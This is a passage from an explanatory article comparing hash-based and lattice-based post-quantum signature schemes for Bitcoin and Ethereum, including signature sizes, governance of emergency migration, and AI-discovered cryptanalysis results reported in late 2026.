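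In an emergency, the extra data from larger signatures would arrive all at once. An ECDSA signature takes about 64 bytes, and the hash-based signature in Solana's plan takes more than 120 times as much. If 100 million owners each made one payment with it, the signatures alone would fill almost 800 gigabytes. Developers can reduce this total. Hash-based signatures can be as small as about 580 bytes, according to the July forum post, and Buterin's plan would combine many owners' proofs into one. Coinbase's requirements included working within Bitcoin's scarce block space and letting independent nodes check everything with limited resources.

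Emergency powers are harder to agree on because they would outlast the emergency. People who can switch off ECDSA can freeze every account that has no backup, and a government or a court might ask them to do it for other reasons. An automatic trigger gives no one that power, but it might not activate if a thief kept his method secret. A vote allows for judgement, but it takes longer and voters can be pressured.

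The networks also differ in how soon they must decide what to do with abandoned coins. Coinbase said that a decision on Satoshi's coins could wait, and Bitcoin's developers are debating the treatment of unmigrated coins separately. Ethereum couldn't postpone the decision if it adopted recovery mode, because its software would need a rule for accounts without a backup. Freezing those accounts would lock out owners who are still alive, unless the network also accepted seed proofs. Leaving them open would let whoever broke the keys first take the coins.

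According to EconoTimes, Qureshi said in December that AI could help developers replace the cryptography while keeping existing tests passing, but that building broad agreement quickly would be harder. Users could start registering backups before that agreement existed, but validators couldn't switch to recovery mode until they knew who had the authority to order it and what to do with the accounts that had no backup.

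## Hash-based and lattice-based signatures compared

Fresh addresses and backup keys can protect coins for a while, but holders can't spend normally again until their network accepts a signature that doesn't depend on elliptic curves. Developers can choose between hash-based signatures, which are large, and lattice-based signatures, which are much smaller but rely on the kind of algebraic structure Drake distrusts. Both families are well developed.

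### A signature made only of hashes

Leslie Lamport described the simplest hash-based signature in 1979. Suppose Alice wants to sign one three-bit message. For each bit, she picks two random secrets, one to reveal if the bit is 0 and one to reveal if it is 1. This gives her six secrets, a0, a1, b0, b1, c0 and c1, and her public key is the list of their hashes. To sign 101, she reveals a1, b0 and c1, and anyone can hash these values and compare the results with the list. To change the message to 111, a forger would need b1, and would have to reverse the hash function to get it.

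If Alice later signs 110 with the same key, she reveals a1, b1 and c0. Onlookers then have both secrets for the last two positions, so they can sign 100 and 111, which she never approved.

A real wallet signs the 256-bit hash of a payment order, so it needs 512 secrets. At 32 bytes each, the signature takes 8,192 bytes and the public key 16,384. The hashes behind two signatures with the same key typically differ in about 128 positions, and a forger can use either secret at those positions. The forger still has to find a payment order whose hash matches the other 128 positions, which takes about 2^128 attempts. A third signature with the same key reduces this to about 2^64 attempts and a fourth to about 2^32, which a laptop can do in minutes.

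Robert Winternitz found a way to sign several bits at once. For a digit from 0 to 15, the signer hashes a secret 15 times in a row and publishes the last value. To sign the digit 9, she reveals the value after nine hashes, and the checker hashes it six more times to reach the published value. This alone would be insecure because anyone could hash the revealed value once more and turn the 9 into a 10. The signer therefore subtracts each digit from 15, adds up the results, and signs the total with extra hash chains. Raising a digit lowers the total, so a forger would have to reverse a hash in one of the extra chains.

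A 256-bit hash has 64 four-bit digits, and the total needs three more, so the signature takes 67 values, or 2,144 bytes. The public key shrinks to 32 bytes, because the checker can compute the ends of all 67 chains from the signature and hash them together. Signing eight bits at a time would halve the signature again but take more than eight times as much hashing. Reusing a key is even less safe with Winternitz chains than with Lamport's scheme, because anyone can use a revealed value to compute every later value in its chain. With the usual settings, a second signature leaves too little security.

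### Many keys under one root, and what a wallet must remember

Few people want an account that can sign only once. Ralph Merkle solved this by putting many one-time keys under a single public key. With eight keys, the signer hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, is the public key. Each signature includes three extra hashes, which the checker combines with the one-time key to recompute the root. Doubling the number of keys adds only one more hash, so with about a million keys, each signature needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

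XMSS, the extended Merkle signature scheme, combines Winternitz chains with a Merkle tree. With a million keys, its signatures take 2,820 bytes. Creating the account requires about a billion hashes, because the signer must compute every chain once to find the tree's root.

XMSS is stateful, so the wallet must keep a record of which keys it has used. A seed phrase can regenerate the keys but not that record. Someone who restores an old backup, or loads the same phrase into two devices, may sign twice with one key without noticing. The wallet also has to record a key as used before it releases the signature, in case the power fails.

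López suggests that a blockchain could keep the record itself, and cites QRL, a network that already uses XMSS. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions, but these numbers don't count every signature. Someone who raises the fee on a stuck payment signs a second transaction with the same number, and messages signed for applications never reach the ledger. A safe counter would have to advance with every signature, whether or not the ledger recorded it. Validators have an easier task because they vote on a fixed schedule, so they can choose the key according to the time. The Ethereum Foundation is developing a variant of XMSS for them.

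### SLH-DSA

NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies SLH-DSA, which doesn't require a wallet to record which keys it has used. SLH-DSA has so many keys that the wallet can pick one at random. The variant with the smallest signatures, 128s, has 2^63. No computer could build a single tree that large, so 128s stacks seven layers of smaller trees, and a one-time key in each tree signs the root of the tree below. The wallet computes only the seven trees it needs for each signature. It derives all keys from one seed, so a key in the upper layers always signs the same root, and repeating that signature reveals nothing new.

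Two messages could still land on the same position at the bottom, so the wallet signs the message itself with a few-time scheme, which stays secure if that happens occasionally. The message determines which secret is used from each of 14 sets of 4,096, and the signature reveals those 14 secrets with the hashes that link them to the public key. The secrets and hashes take 2,912 bytes, the seven layers take 4,928, and a 16-byte random value brings the total to 7,856.

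Those hashes are 16 bytes long, half the length in the XMSS example. Quarkslab's *SLHDSA* explains that the scheme's security depends on how hard it is to reverse the hash function and on related properties, but not on how hard it is to find collisions. A collision attack like those on MD5 and SHA-1 would therefore not by itself let anyone forge an SLH-DSA signature, which partly answers Yehuda Lindell's point about the record of hash functions.

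The scheme allows more signatures per key than a wallet needs. In a presentation on smaller variants, NIST noted that each key can safely produce 2^64 signatures, which would take more than 500,000 years at a million a second. NIST plans to standardise variants with lower limits and smaller signatures, but signers who exceed those limits run a higher risk.

SLH-DSA also has a "fast" variant, 128f, with 22 layers of much shorter trees. It needs about a twentieth of the hashing to sign, but its signatures are more than twice as large and take about three times as much hashing to check. That suits a blockchain poorly, because one wallet signs and thousands of nodes download and check the signature.

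### Equations with noise

Lattice-based signatures start from a problem that looks like school algebra. A small example has two unknowns, x and y, and uses arithmetic modulo 31, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 30. Someone chooses x = 4 and y = 7, computes the answers to three equations, and changes each answer by 1 before publishing it.

| Equation (modulo 31) | Exact answer | Published answer |
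|---|---|---|
| 3x + 5y | 16 | 17 |
| 8x + 2y | 15 | 14 |
| 7x + 4y | 25 | 24 |

With the exact answers, any two equations give x = 4 and y = 7 by elimination. With the published answers, the first two give x = 12 and y = 21. These values are far off because elimination multiplies the equations by large numbers before combining them, which also multiplies the errors. Putting 12 and 21 into the third equation gives 13 instead of 24, which shows that they are wrong but not how to correct them.

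A computer can try all 961 pairs here and find that only 4 and 7 fit every equation to within 1. Learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, uses hundreds or thousands of unknowns, so nobody can try every combination.

The three exact answers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. All the points produced by different choices of x and y form a regular grid, called a lattice. The published answers give a point just off the grid, and recovering x and y means finding the grid point nearest to it. This is easy in three dimensions but hard in a thousand, because the best known methods for well-chosen grids take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Nobody has proved that a faster method can't exist.

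### How ML-DSA and FN-DSA shrink their keys

In ML-DSA-44, the smallest standard version of ML-DSA, the private key includes 1,024 unknowns between −2 and 2. If s stands for these unknowns, A for the table of coefficients and e for the small errors, then the noisy answers are t = As + e. Anyone can know A and t.

Blockstream's *Falcon, Dilithium, and the Fall of Hawk*, a review of lattice signatures for Bitcoin that uses the older names for FN-DSA and ML-DSA, points out that ML-DSA follows the same pattern as Bitcoin's Schnorr signatures. The wallet picks a random y, rounds Ay and hashes the result together with the message to get a challenge c. It then publishes c and

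z = y + cs.

The checker computes Az − ct, which differs from Ay only by small errors. Rounding and a short hint remove these errors, so the checker can recompute the hash and compare it with c. Some values of z would reveal information about s, so the wallet discards them and starts again, needing about four attempts per signature on average.

ML-DSA uses a table of coefficients for 1,024 equations in 1,024 unknowns, which has more than a million entries. It builds the table from blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns. Each row in a block is the previous one shifted by one place, with a change of sign where a number wraps round, so 256 numbers determine all 65,536 in the block. A lattice with this kind of pattern is called structured. The noisy answers in the public key also stand for whole blocks when the checker multiplies them by c. Written out in full, those blocks would take about 328 kilobytes.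 The public key takes 1,312 bytes, including a 32-byte seed from which anyone can generate the table, A.

In FN-DSA, by contrast, the public key describes a lattice, and the private key is a set of unusually short vectors that generate the same lattice. The wallet hashes the message to a point and uses the short vectors to find a lattice point close to it. The checker only has to confirm that the signature is on the lattice and close enough to the hashed point. Someone who has only the public key can generate lattice points too, but can't find one close enough.

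According to Blockstream, earlier schemes of this type rounded to a nearby lattice point, and each signature leaked a little about the shape of the private key. FN-DSA avoids the leak by choosing among nearby points at random, with probabilities that don't depend on which short vectors the wallet holds. It also uses a structured lattice, in which 512 numbers replace a block of 262,144, so the smaller version has an 897-byte public key.

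The regularity that shrinks the keys might also help an attacker. a16z crypto describes this as a general trade-off in post-quantum cryptography, and Anthropic's results of 30 November concern lattices with this kind of structure.

### How many signatures fit in a megabyte

The table's sizes for ML-DSA-44 come from Open Quantum Safe, a project that maintains post-quantum software. Those for the hash-based variants come from Project Eleven's *SLH-DSA*, and the FN-DSA figures are Blockstream's. A megabyte here is one million bytes, and the counts leave out everything else in a transaction.

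| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per megabyte | Signatures with public keys per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 33 | 64 | 15,625 | 10,309 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | 1,501 | 639 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 413 | 267 |
| SLH-DSA-128s (small) | 32 | 7,856 | 127 | 126 |
| SLH-DSA-128f (fast) | 32 | 17,088 | 58 | 58 |

The FN-DSA sizes could still change slightly because NIST hasn't finished the standard. Perlner's 2025 talk, *FIPS 206 Status Update*, described the first draft as basically written and awaiting approval. wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization* later noted that NIST still hadn't published it.

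The network determines which of the last two columns matters. On Bitcoin, a payment from a hashed address has to include the public key. On Ethereum, nodes compute an ECDSA public key from the signature, so payments don't need to include it. López notes that ordinary FN-DSA doesn't allow this, and that a version that does has signatures roughly twice as long. An Ethereum account could instead store its public key once and send only the signature with each payment, which would favour FN-DSA.

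Blockstream recommends larger versions for Bitcoin, at category 3 or above on NIST's post-quantum security scale of 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest), because coins can stay under the same key for decades. Apple and Cloudflare also chose at least category 3 for their lattice-based encryption. At category 3, an ML-DSA public key and signature together take 5,261 bytes. FN-DSA has no category 3 version, but its category 5 version takes only 3,073 bytes, less than even ML-DSA-44.

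A public key and signature together take 7,219 bytes in the largest version of ML-DSA, less than the 7,888 bytes in the smallest SLH-DSA variant. Lattice users can therefore add a lot of security margin before losing their size advantage.

### Signing, checking and hardware wallets

Checking signatures is unlikely to be the bottleneck for either family. An SLH-DSA-128s signature takes around 2,000 hashes to check. At the hashing speed NIST measured for signing on a desktop-class processor, this takes about a fifth of a millisecond, or about 25 milliseconds for a megabyte of signatures. Blockstream found that FN-DSA was the fastest to check of the three lattice schemes it studied.

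The two kinds of signature differ more in the work needed to sign. NIST measured SLH-DSA-128s signing at 2.2 million hashes and about 645 million processor cycles, which took 0.2 seconds. A hardware wallet with a 100-megahertz chip would need more than six seconds even if it did as much work per cycle as the processor NIST used, and most small chips do less. The owner of a savings account might accept the delay, but an exchange that signs thousands of payments an hour would need faster equipment. The code is simple, though, and a hardware wallet already contains a hash function.

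XMSS, by contrast, can sign quickly, but at the same assumed speed the small chip would take about 50 minutes to create an account with a million one-time keys. An account with 1,024 keys would take three seconds and would be enough for many people, as long as the wallet kept a correct count of the keys it had used.

Programmers generally find ML-DSA the easiest lattice scheme to implement securely because it uses only whole-number arithmetic. Widely used software libraries, including OpenSSL and Apple's CryptoKit, already support it. FN-DSA is much harder to implement securely because its signing method uses floating-point numbers, which different processors may round differently. If two devices produced different signatures for the same hashed message, the signatures could expose information about the private key. Thomas Pornin, one of FN-DSA's designers, called it "by far the most complicated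 cryptographic algorithm I have ever implemented", according to a16z crypto.

Blockstream considers these problems manageable. Programmers can replace the floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that gives identical results on every device, though this makes signing about 15 times slower. The larger version of FN-DSA normally needs about 90 kilobytes of working memory, but a hardware wallet can sign with 16 kilobytes if it takes twice as long. Slow signing is easier to accept than slow checking because a bitcoin owner signs once, while every node checks the signature.

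*FALCON with message recovery, a specification* (Günther, Lyubashevsky and Schmidt, 2026) says that NIST recommends FN-DSA where small keys and signatures are particularly important. Blockchains fit that description. However, Project Eleven warns that FN-DSA is harder to build into hardware than ML-DSA or SLH-DSA.

With any of the NIST schemes, merchants could also no longer generate customers' addresses from an xpub. They can do so now because adding a number to the private key adds a matching point to the public key. Hashing destroys this relation. Lattices preserve a similar one, but Blockstream found no method ready to use. The only published method for FN-DSA expands signatures to about 23.7 kilobytes, and the methods for ML-DSA either need non-standard signature verification or lack a complete security proof.

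### Sharing a key and merging signatures

Schnorr signatures suit custodians who split a private key among several machines, because the response in each signature is a sum and each machine can contribute its own part. An ordinary hash-based signature has no such sum, so the machines would have to compute millions of hashes jointly without revealing their inputs to one another, which is possible in principle but very slow.

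A network can instead accept several separate signatures. This is simple and robust, but two SLH-DSA-128s signatures take 15,712 bytes, and the public can see how many people had to sign.

Lattices look more promising because their signing formula, z = y + cs, is also a sum, so machines could each hold part of y and s. But the machines would have to agree on when to discard an attempt without leaking their parts, and the errors they contribute add up. A wish list in a Bitcoin developers' discussion, *PQC*, still includes a lattice scheme for shared signing that avoids enormous keys and signatures. Shared signing may eventually be an advantage of lattices, but a custodian can't rely on it yet.

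Ethereum's validators have a different need, because the network has to combine tens of thousands of their votes. BLS does this today, and the Ethereum Foundation says no post-quantum scheme has an equivalent. Replacing BLS has also become more urgent. Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network’s Cryptography Is ‘No Longer Comfortably Safe’*, reports Buterin's statement on 6 December that a nation state might be able to break the curve behind BLS, although Buterin was relying on rumours rather than a published attack.

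Signatures from either family can be merged with a SNARK, which proves that all of them are valid without including them. Ethereum's developers plan to do this with hash-based signatures. In October a16z crypto released a lattice-based alternative called Aerie, which combines FN-DSA signatures. Faridi (2026) reports that Aerie is fast enough for a network of Ethereum's size, where about 32,000 validators vote in each 12-second slot. But Aerie is new and hasn't been studied for as long as ML-DSA and FN-DSA.

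### What each family takes for granted

No one has proved that SHA-256 or Keccak-256 is secure either. SLH-DSA has a security proof, but it shows only that a forger would have to break some property of the hash function.

Lattice signatures don't avoid this risk, because ML-DSA and FN-DSA also hash the message. A serious failure of hash functions would threaten users of both SLH-DSA and ML-DSA, but ML-DSA users also face the chance that somebody finds a damaging attack on structured lattices. Bitcoin and Ethereum also need hash functions for addresses and for linking blocks. López similarly argues that, for Ethereum, lattices introduce a new hardness assumption and hash-based signatures don't.

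The pseudonymous Bitcoin developer conduition (2026), in *PQC*, puts this conservatism first among the reasons Bitcoin researchers pay more attention to hashes. The argument is strong on the mathematics, but it doesn't cover software mistakes, lost records of one-time keys, or the extra storage that larger signatures need, and lattices can be the better choice on those grounds.

The chance L may also be small. Blockstream observes that researchers have studied lattice cryptography for nearly three decades, longer than they had studied elliptic-curve cryptography when Bitcoin adopted it. NIST's competition gave many of them a reason to look for weaknesses. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* adds that the mathematics behind ML-DSA also supports ML-KEM, the most widely deployed post-quantum scheme. The article promotes a16z crypto's own lattice-based software, so the firm has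 an interest in saying this, but Apple and Cloudflare have put lattice encryption into products. Wide use improves the code and attracts more scrutiny, but it can't prove that the underlying problem is hard.

### How the AI argument shifts the choice

In October Buterin warned that lattices may "take serious hits" within two years, and gave this as a reason to design Ethereum around hashes alone. In the terms of the comparison above, he was arguing that AI raises L much more than H. This applies Drake's argument about structure to the replacement signatures.

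The best evidence available to Drake was the July attack on HAWK. Researchers at Anthropic showed that recovering a HAWK key required solving a lattice problem only about half the size its designers had assumed. They recovered a full key for a small test version, but the versions proposed for real use remained impractical to break. The designers withdrew the scheme because doubling its size to compensate would have removed its main attraction. HAWK relied on newer assumptions than ML-DSA or FN-DSA, but the attack still shows that a structural shortcut can go unnoticed through years of expert review.

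If AI makes years of study weaker evidence that lattice-based signatures are secure, it does the same for hash-based ones. Buterin's case therefore depends on the difference in structure between the two, and nobody has measured how much that difference affects an AI system's ability to find attacks.

"Serious hits" could mean a complete break or the loss of some bits of security. By December Buterin seemed to have the milder outcome in mind. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reports that he considered complete breaks unlikely but thought some systems might need longer keys and become slower.

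Having to switch to longer lattice keys would be a nuisance for a website, whose operator could install a new key and discard the old one. On a blockchain, every holder would have to move their coins again, and abandoned coins would stay under the weaker keys. Even this milder outcome is a reason for a blockchain to prefer hash-based signatures, or to start with the largest lattice keys it can handle.

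The companies with unpublished findings have given some support to lattice-based signatures. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the weaknesses their researchers had found do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. The two companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. Their statement covers only what they have found so far, but they have more capable models than the public does and a strong reason not to migrate to something they expect to break.

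EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* reports that, in the October dispute over Ethereum's design, a16z crypto objected to merging hash-based signatures through layers of SNARKs because the machinery is complicated and could contain its own flaws. Eli Ben-Sasson replied that AI systems might exploit the mathematical structure of lattices. Both had commercial interests, since a16z crypto has built lattice-based tools and Ben-Sasson's company, StarkWare, relies on hash-based proofs.

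Their arguments concern different failures, so both can be correct. A flaw in the software might appear in the first year, but developers could usually repair it without replacing everyone's keys. A mathematical attack on lattices might never come, but if it did, holders would need new keys. Validators' votes need the complicated merging software most. For a single payment, a node can check an SLH-DSA signature using only a hash function, so a16z crypto's objection is much weaker there.

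### Using two families together

A network could require both a lattice-based and a hash-based signature on every payment. An FN-DSA-512 signature would add 666 bytes to the 7,856 bytes of an SLH-DSA-128s signature, so a megabyte would hold 117 pairs instead of 127 SLH-DSA signatures alone. That is a small increase for a network already using SLH-DSA. The second signature would mainly protect against a flaw in SLH-DSA's design or software, because a serious failure of hash functions would probably damage FN-DSA as well.

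Bitcoin developers are discussing a smaller combination. Kim's *Hashes, Lattices, and the Shape of Bitcoin's Quantum Defense* describes pairing a lattice signature with an existing Schnorr signature. With FN-DSA-512, each pair would take 730 bytes, so about 1,370 would fit in a megabyte. But if the same advances could break both Schnorr and lattice signatures, Schnorr would add as little protection as ECDSA.

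An address could also commit to two keys, an FN-DSA key for everyday payments and an SLH-DSA key kept in reserve. Each payment would be 32 bytes larger because it would include the hash of the unused key. As long as the network accepts either key, a thief needs to break only the weaker one, so somebody would still have to decide when to disable FN-DSA. But every new account would have a backup key from the start, which avoids the unregistered accounts that complicate Qureshi's recovery mode.

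Blockstream suggests swapping the two families' roles, with a compact hash-based signature for everyday use and FN-DSA for the rare cases when a wallet has lost its record of used keys. This saves space, but the coins' safety then depends on lattices even if the owner never uses the lattice key. Until NIST completes FN-DSA, Blockstream prefers hash-based signatures alone for Bitcoin.

Ethereum can use different signature schemes for validators and individual accounts. Gabriel Shapiro, general counsel of the crypto firm Delphi Labs, proposed keeping the hash-based plan while allowing lattice signatures for individual accounts later, if they hold up against AI-assisted attacks. Buterin agreed, EconoTimes reports. An account holder who chose FN-DSA would mostly risk their own coins in exchange for lower fees, but a broken validator scheme would endanger everyone.

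## Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026

In October, Vitalik Buterin argued that Ethereum should trust hashes over lattices. The strongest recent evidence at the time was an attack on HAWK, a scheme that NIST had never standardised. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind the lattice standards ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the second of which browsers use to agree on encryption keys. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, and the other three strengthen the case for lattices without that structure. None of the papers gives an attack on ECDSA. The new algorithm would not help attack the standard versions of ML-DSA and ML-KEM, even on a large quantum computer.

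### What the papers claim

Unreleased Claude models found the results. The attack applies to module lattices, the kind ML-DSA uses. Such a lattice is built from a table of square blocks, and each row in a block is a shifted copy of the one above. The lattice's degree n is the number of rows in a block, and its rank k is roughly the number of blocks along one side of the table. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, has n = 256 and k = 4.

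A panel of outside cryptographers saw the results before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main claim as a quasi-polynomial-time quantum attack on some structured versions of learning with errors. Anthropic told the group it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured. It had also found no better quantum attack on the unstructured schemes. The group considered this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices can withstand quantum computers.

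A failed search proves more when the searchers tried harder. The group therefore urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. Such records would also help in assessing elliptic curves, because the companies have mostly published their successes.

Switching to unstructured lattices to be safe from this attack is less practical for a blockchain than for a web browser. FrodoKEM, an unstructured encryption scheme, has public keys of about 10 kilobytes, which a browser could tolerate. But blockchains need signatures, and without the shifted rows, three ML-DSA-44 public keys would take up nearly a megabyte. A developer who gave up the structure would also lose the main reason for choosing lattices over hashes.

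### Two weeks of review

Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the American government on 16 November, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) gives Drake's account of what followed. The package contained about 26 results. Anthropic planned to publish on 25 November, moved the date to the 27th because of Thanksgiving, and then to the 30th. Over that last weekend, people online speculated that an AI company had broken the encryption protecting the whole internet, and some later claimed the papers broke Bitcoin or RSA.

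Charles Hoskinson, who founded the Cardano blockchain and had been briefed on the work, posted a hash of the attack paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that another user recovered the title by having two AI models guess plausible wordings. A hash doesn't hide text that can be guessed, and an expert can predict most of the words in a lattice paper's title.

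Drake blamed careless leaks. He thought too many people had been told, and that they should have used an encrypted messenger such as Signal instead of Slack. He still considered the review worthwhile and said its organisers wanted to make the group more permanent, ideally as an independent non-profit. The episode casts doubt on his proposal to announce an attack on ECDSA but withhold the method. The reviewers of a harmless result couldn't keep its existence secret for two weeks. The attack method would have to stay secret throughout a migration that could take years, and thieves would pay well for it.

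Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't published the result once the rumours began, since it threatened nobody. Publishing a practical attack on ECDSA would be much harder to justify.

### Exponential and quasi-polynomial growth

Cryptographers had believed that the best attack on these lattices must take exponential time, which means that adding a fixed amount to n multiplies the work by a fixed factor. In polynomial time, the work grows only as n raised to a fixed exponent. In quasi-polynomial time, which lies between the two, the exponent grows with n, but only as fast as a power of the logarithm of n. The table compares an example of each, with logarithms to base 2.

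| n | Polynomial: n³ | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log n) | Exponential: 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^12 | 2^16 | 2^16 |
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

Designers care about this because it determines how much longer keys must be to make an attack harder. To raise security from 64 bits to 128 against an attack that takes 2^n steps, they need only double n. If the attack takes n^(log n) steps, n must rise roughly tenfold, from 256 to about 2,500.

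Aaronson concluded that some of the main post-quantum schemes "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". He meant this in the theorist's sense, in which a problem is hard only if the work needed to solve it grows fast enough as n increases without limit. He also said the attack posed no imminent danger, because it needs a quantum computer and its constants are so large, but he added that researchers very often improve constants.

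### Why n = 256 gives no cost estimate

The Cryptography Incident Review Group gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), omitting further factors polynomial in the size of the input. Here poly(k) is an unspecified polynomial in k. For a fixed k it is a constant, so the running time is quasi-polynomial in n.

The formula describes how the work grows for very large n, so it can't give the number of operations for n = 256. Ignoring poly(k) gives 2^64 operations, which sounds alarmingly low, but this figure is meaningless and would be about 2^44 with a natural logarithm. The formula is also compatible with much higher figures. With k = 4, it gives 2^256 if poly(k) is k, 2^1,024 if it is k², and 2^40,960 if it is 10k³.

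The group counted the algorithm's operations with help from AI models, which also made the attack more efficient. It found that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest standard versions, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a trillion operations a second since the Big Bang, they would have completed about 2^365 by now. By comparison, Google's quantum attack on secp256k1 needs about 2^26 Toffoli gates.

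According to Basis Desk, Drake said that Anthropic's estimate had fallen from about 2^10,000 operations to 2^1,000 before publication. Another tenfold cut in the exponent would bring it to 100, below the roughly 128 bits of security that the smallest versions should provide. But early estimates for a new algorithm are often loose, and tightening one doesn't make the algorithm faster. The group's statement also puts the number of operations far above 2^1,000, so the true exponent is higher than Drake's figure suggests.

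The theoretical speedup appears only when the blocks get larger, and the standards raise security by adding more blocks instead. ML-DSA goes from 4 by 4 blocks in ML-DSA-44 to 8 by 7 in its strongest version, and every block keeps 256 rows. With n fixed, the only part of the formula that changes is poly(k), which is in the exponent. If poly(k) were k², doubling k from 4 to 8 would raise the number of steps the attack needs from 2^1,024 to 2^4,096.

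FN-DSA is an exception because its designers raise security by increasing the degree n, from 512 in one version to 1,024 in the other. Both degrees are far smaller than the attack needs, and Ryan sees no break of FN-DSA, but he includes it among the standards whose strength cryptographers should reassess. The group's attack estimate covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so Bitcoin developers who prefer FN-DSA for its small signatures should want a separate estimate.

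The review group expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future and leaves open whether this will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic was more confident. It tried to extend the method into a practical threat to widely used schemes and concluded that it couldn't, according to *What Anthropic’s lattice cryptography papers actually found* (Chowdhary, 2026). That is useful evidence from the people who knew the method best, but other researchers had barely started working on the method when Anthropic announced it.

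### Attacks that follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A separate line of work does concern ordinary computers. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that, even when each condition involves only three variables, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had refuted this. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

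The result matters to cryptographers because they can write the search for a secret key as a satisfiability problem whose variables include the bits of the key. A faster method for solving satisfiability problems then gives a faster attack, provided they can keep the number of variables small enough.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applies this idea to structured lattices. ChatGPT wrote the manuscript, dated 21 November, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It starts with a version of the problem in which every unknown is 0 or 1, then extends the method to other cases, including unstructured ones. The attacks are subexponential, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than the size of the problem. The gain is slight, since the exponent is only divided by the square root of a logarithm. The review group mentions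 "slightly subexponential-time attacks" and treats them as separate from Anthropic's result. The group doesn't name a paper, but Smart's fits the description.

Smart's manuscript claims no practical attack, and OpenAI's algorithm is unlikely to lead to one. The day after the announcement, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version of the algorithm simply tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for it to do better. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had verified with the proof checker Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound.

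The same refutation led to a theoretical advance on elliptic curves. Researchers in Bochum published a classical algorithm for elliptic curve discrete logarithms at the end of October, according to *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a short item that the reader kjfriedo sent to the Czech technology site Root.cz. For curves over a prime field of b bits, the algorithm's expected running time is 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))). The best earlier general methods took exponential time. A team at Zhejiang University followed with a version that makes no random choices, but it depends on a construction that OpenAI has not described.

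The Bochum algorithm covers the family of curves that includes secp256k1, so by December there was a public advance on the problem behind ECDSA. The algorithm had not yet appeared when Yehuda Lindell and Lucien Bourdon assessed Drake's October post. But it has the same limitation as the lattice attack, because the O leaves a constant unspecified and neither team gives the number of steps for a 256-bit curve. If the constant were 1, the formula would give about 2^152 steps for such a curve, more than the 2^128 of the rho method, and the new algorithm would be faster than rho only on curves of more than 65,536 bits. If the thresholds Szeider found also apply to it, it would do no better than guessing keys on any usable curve.

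kjfriedo suggests that this work may explain why Bruce Schneier wrote that P-256 was broken and why the NSA kept only the larger curves P-384 and P-521. The published algorithm is a poor explanation on its own, because nothing in its running time singles out 256 bits as too few and 384 as enough. An agency that drew the line there because of an attack would need to know what the attack costs, and nobody has published that.

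### Advice to people who use lattices

Anthropic said the attack had made it somewhat less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, though it still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among "the strongest public key algorithms available". Anthropic and the review group both advised organisations to continue migrating. The group's main reason was that RSA and elliptic curves can be broken with far fewer quantum operations than the new attack needs, so delay would leave people relying on the weaker systems for longer.

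The group also recommended using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. All three are harder to do on a blockchain. The largest version of ML-DSA saves little space over SLH-DSA, and replacing a scheme later means asking every holder to move their coins.

Ryan, whose advice is the most relaxed, tells operators who already use ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a hurried change than through the attack. He advises those still planning to adopt lattices to watch for guidance from experts and standards bodies, which he expects to take weeks or months. Bitcoin and Ethereum belong to the second group because neither yet has lattice signatures for ordinary payments, so their developers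 can wait for that guidance without having to replace anything.

NIST had not commented on the results when Ryan wrote on 1 December. Soghoian records that it issued a statement on 3 December about what recent research means for cryptographic security, and he criticises the statement for what it left out. He argues that NIST should speak for the government on encryption instead of the NSA, and that officials should brief cryptographers and let them talk. NIST already has alternatives to structured lattices. Its backup for ML-KEM is HQC, which depends on different mathematics but only encrypts, so it can't authorise payments. For those, NIST has SLH-DSA. The review group strongly recommended that NIST standardise more schemes of diverse designs, even less efficient ones.

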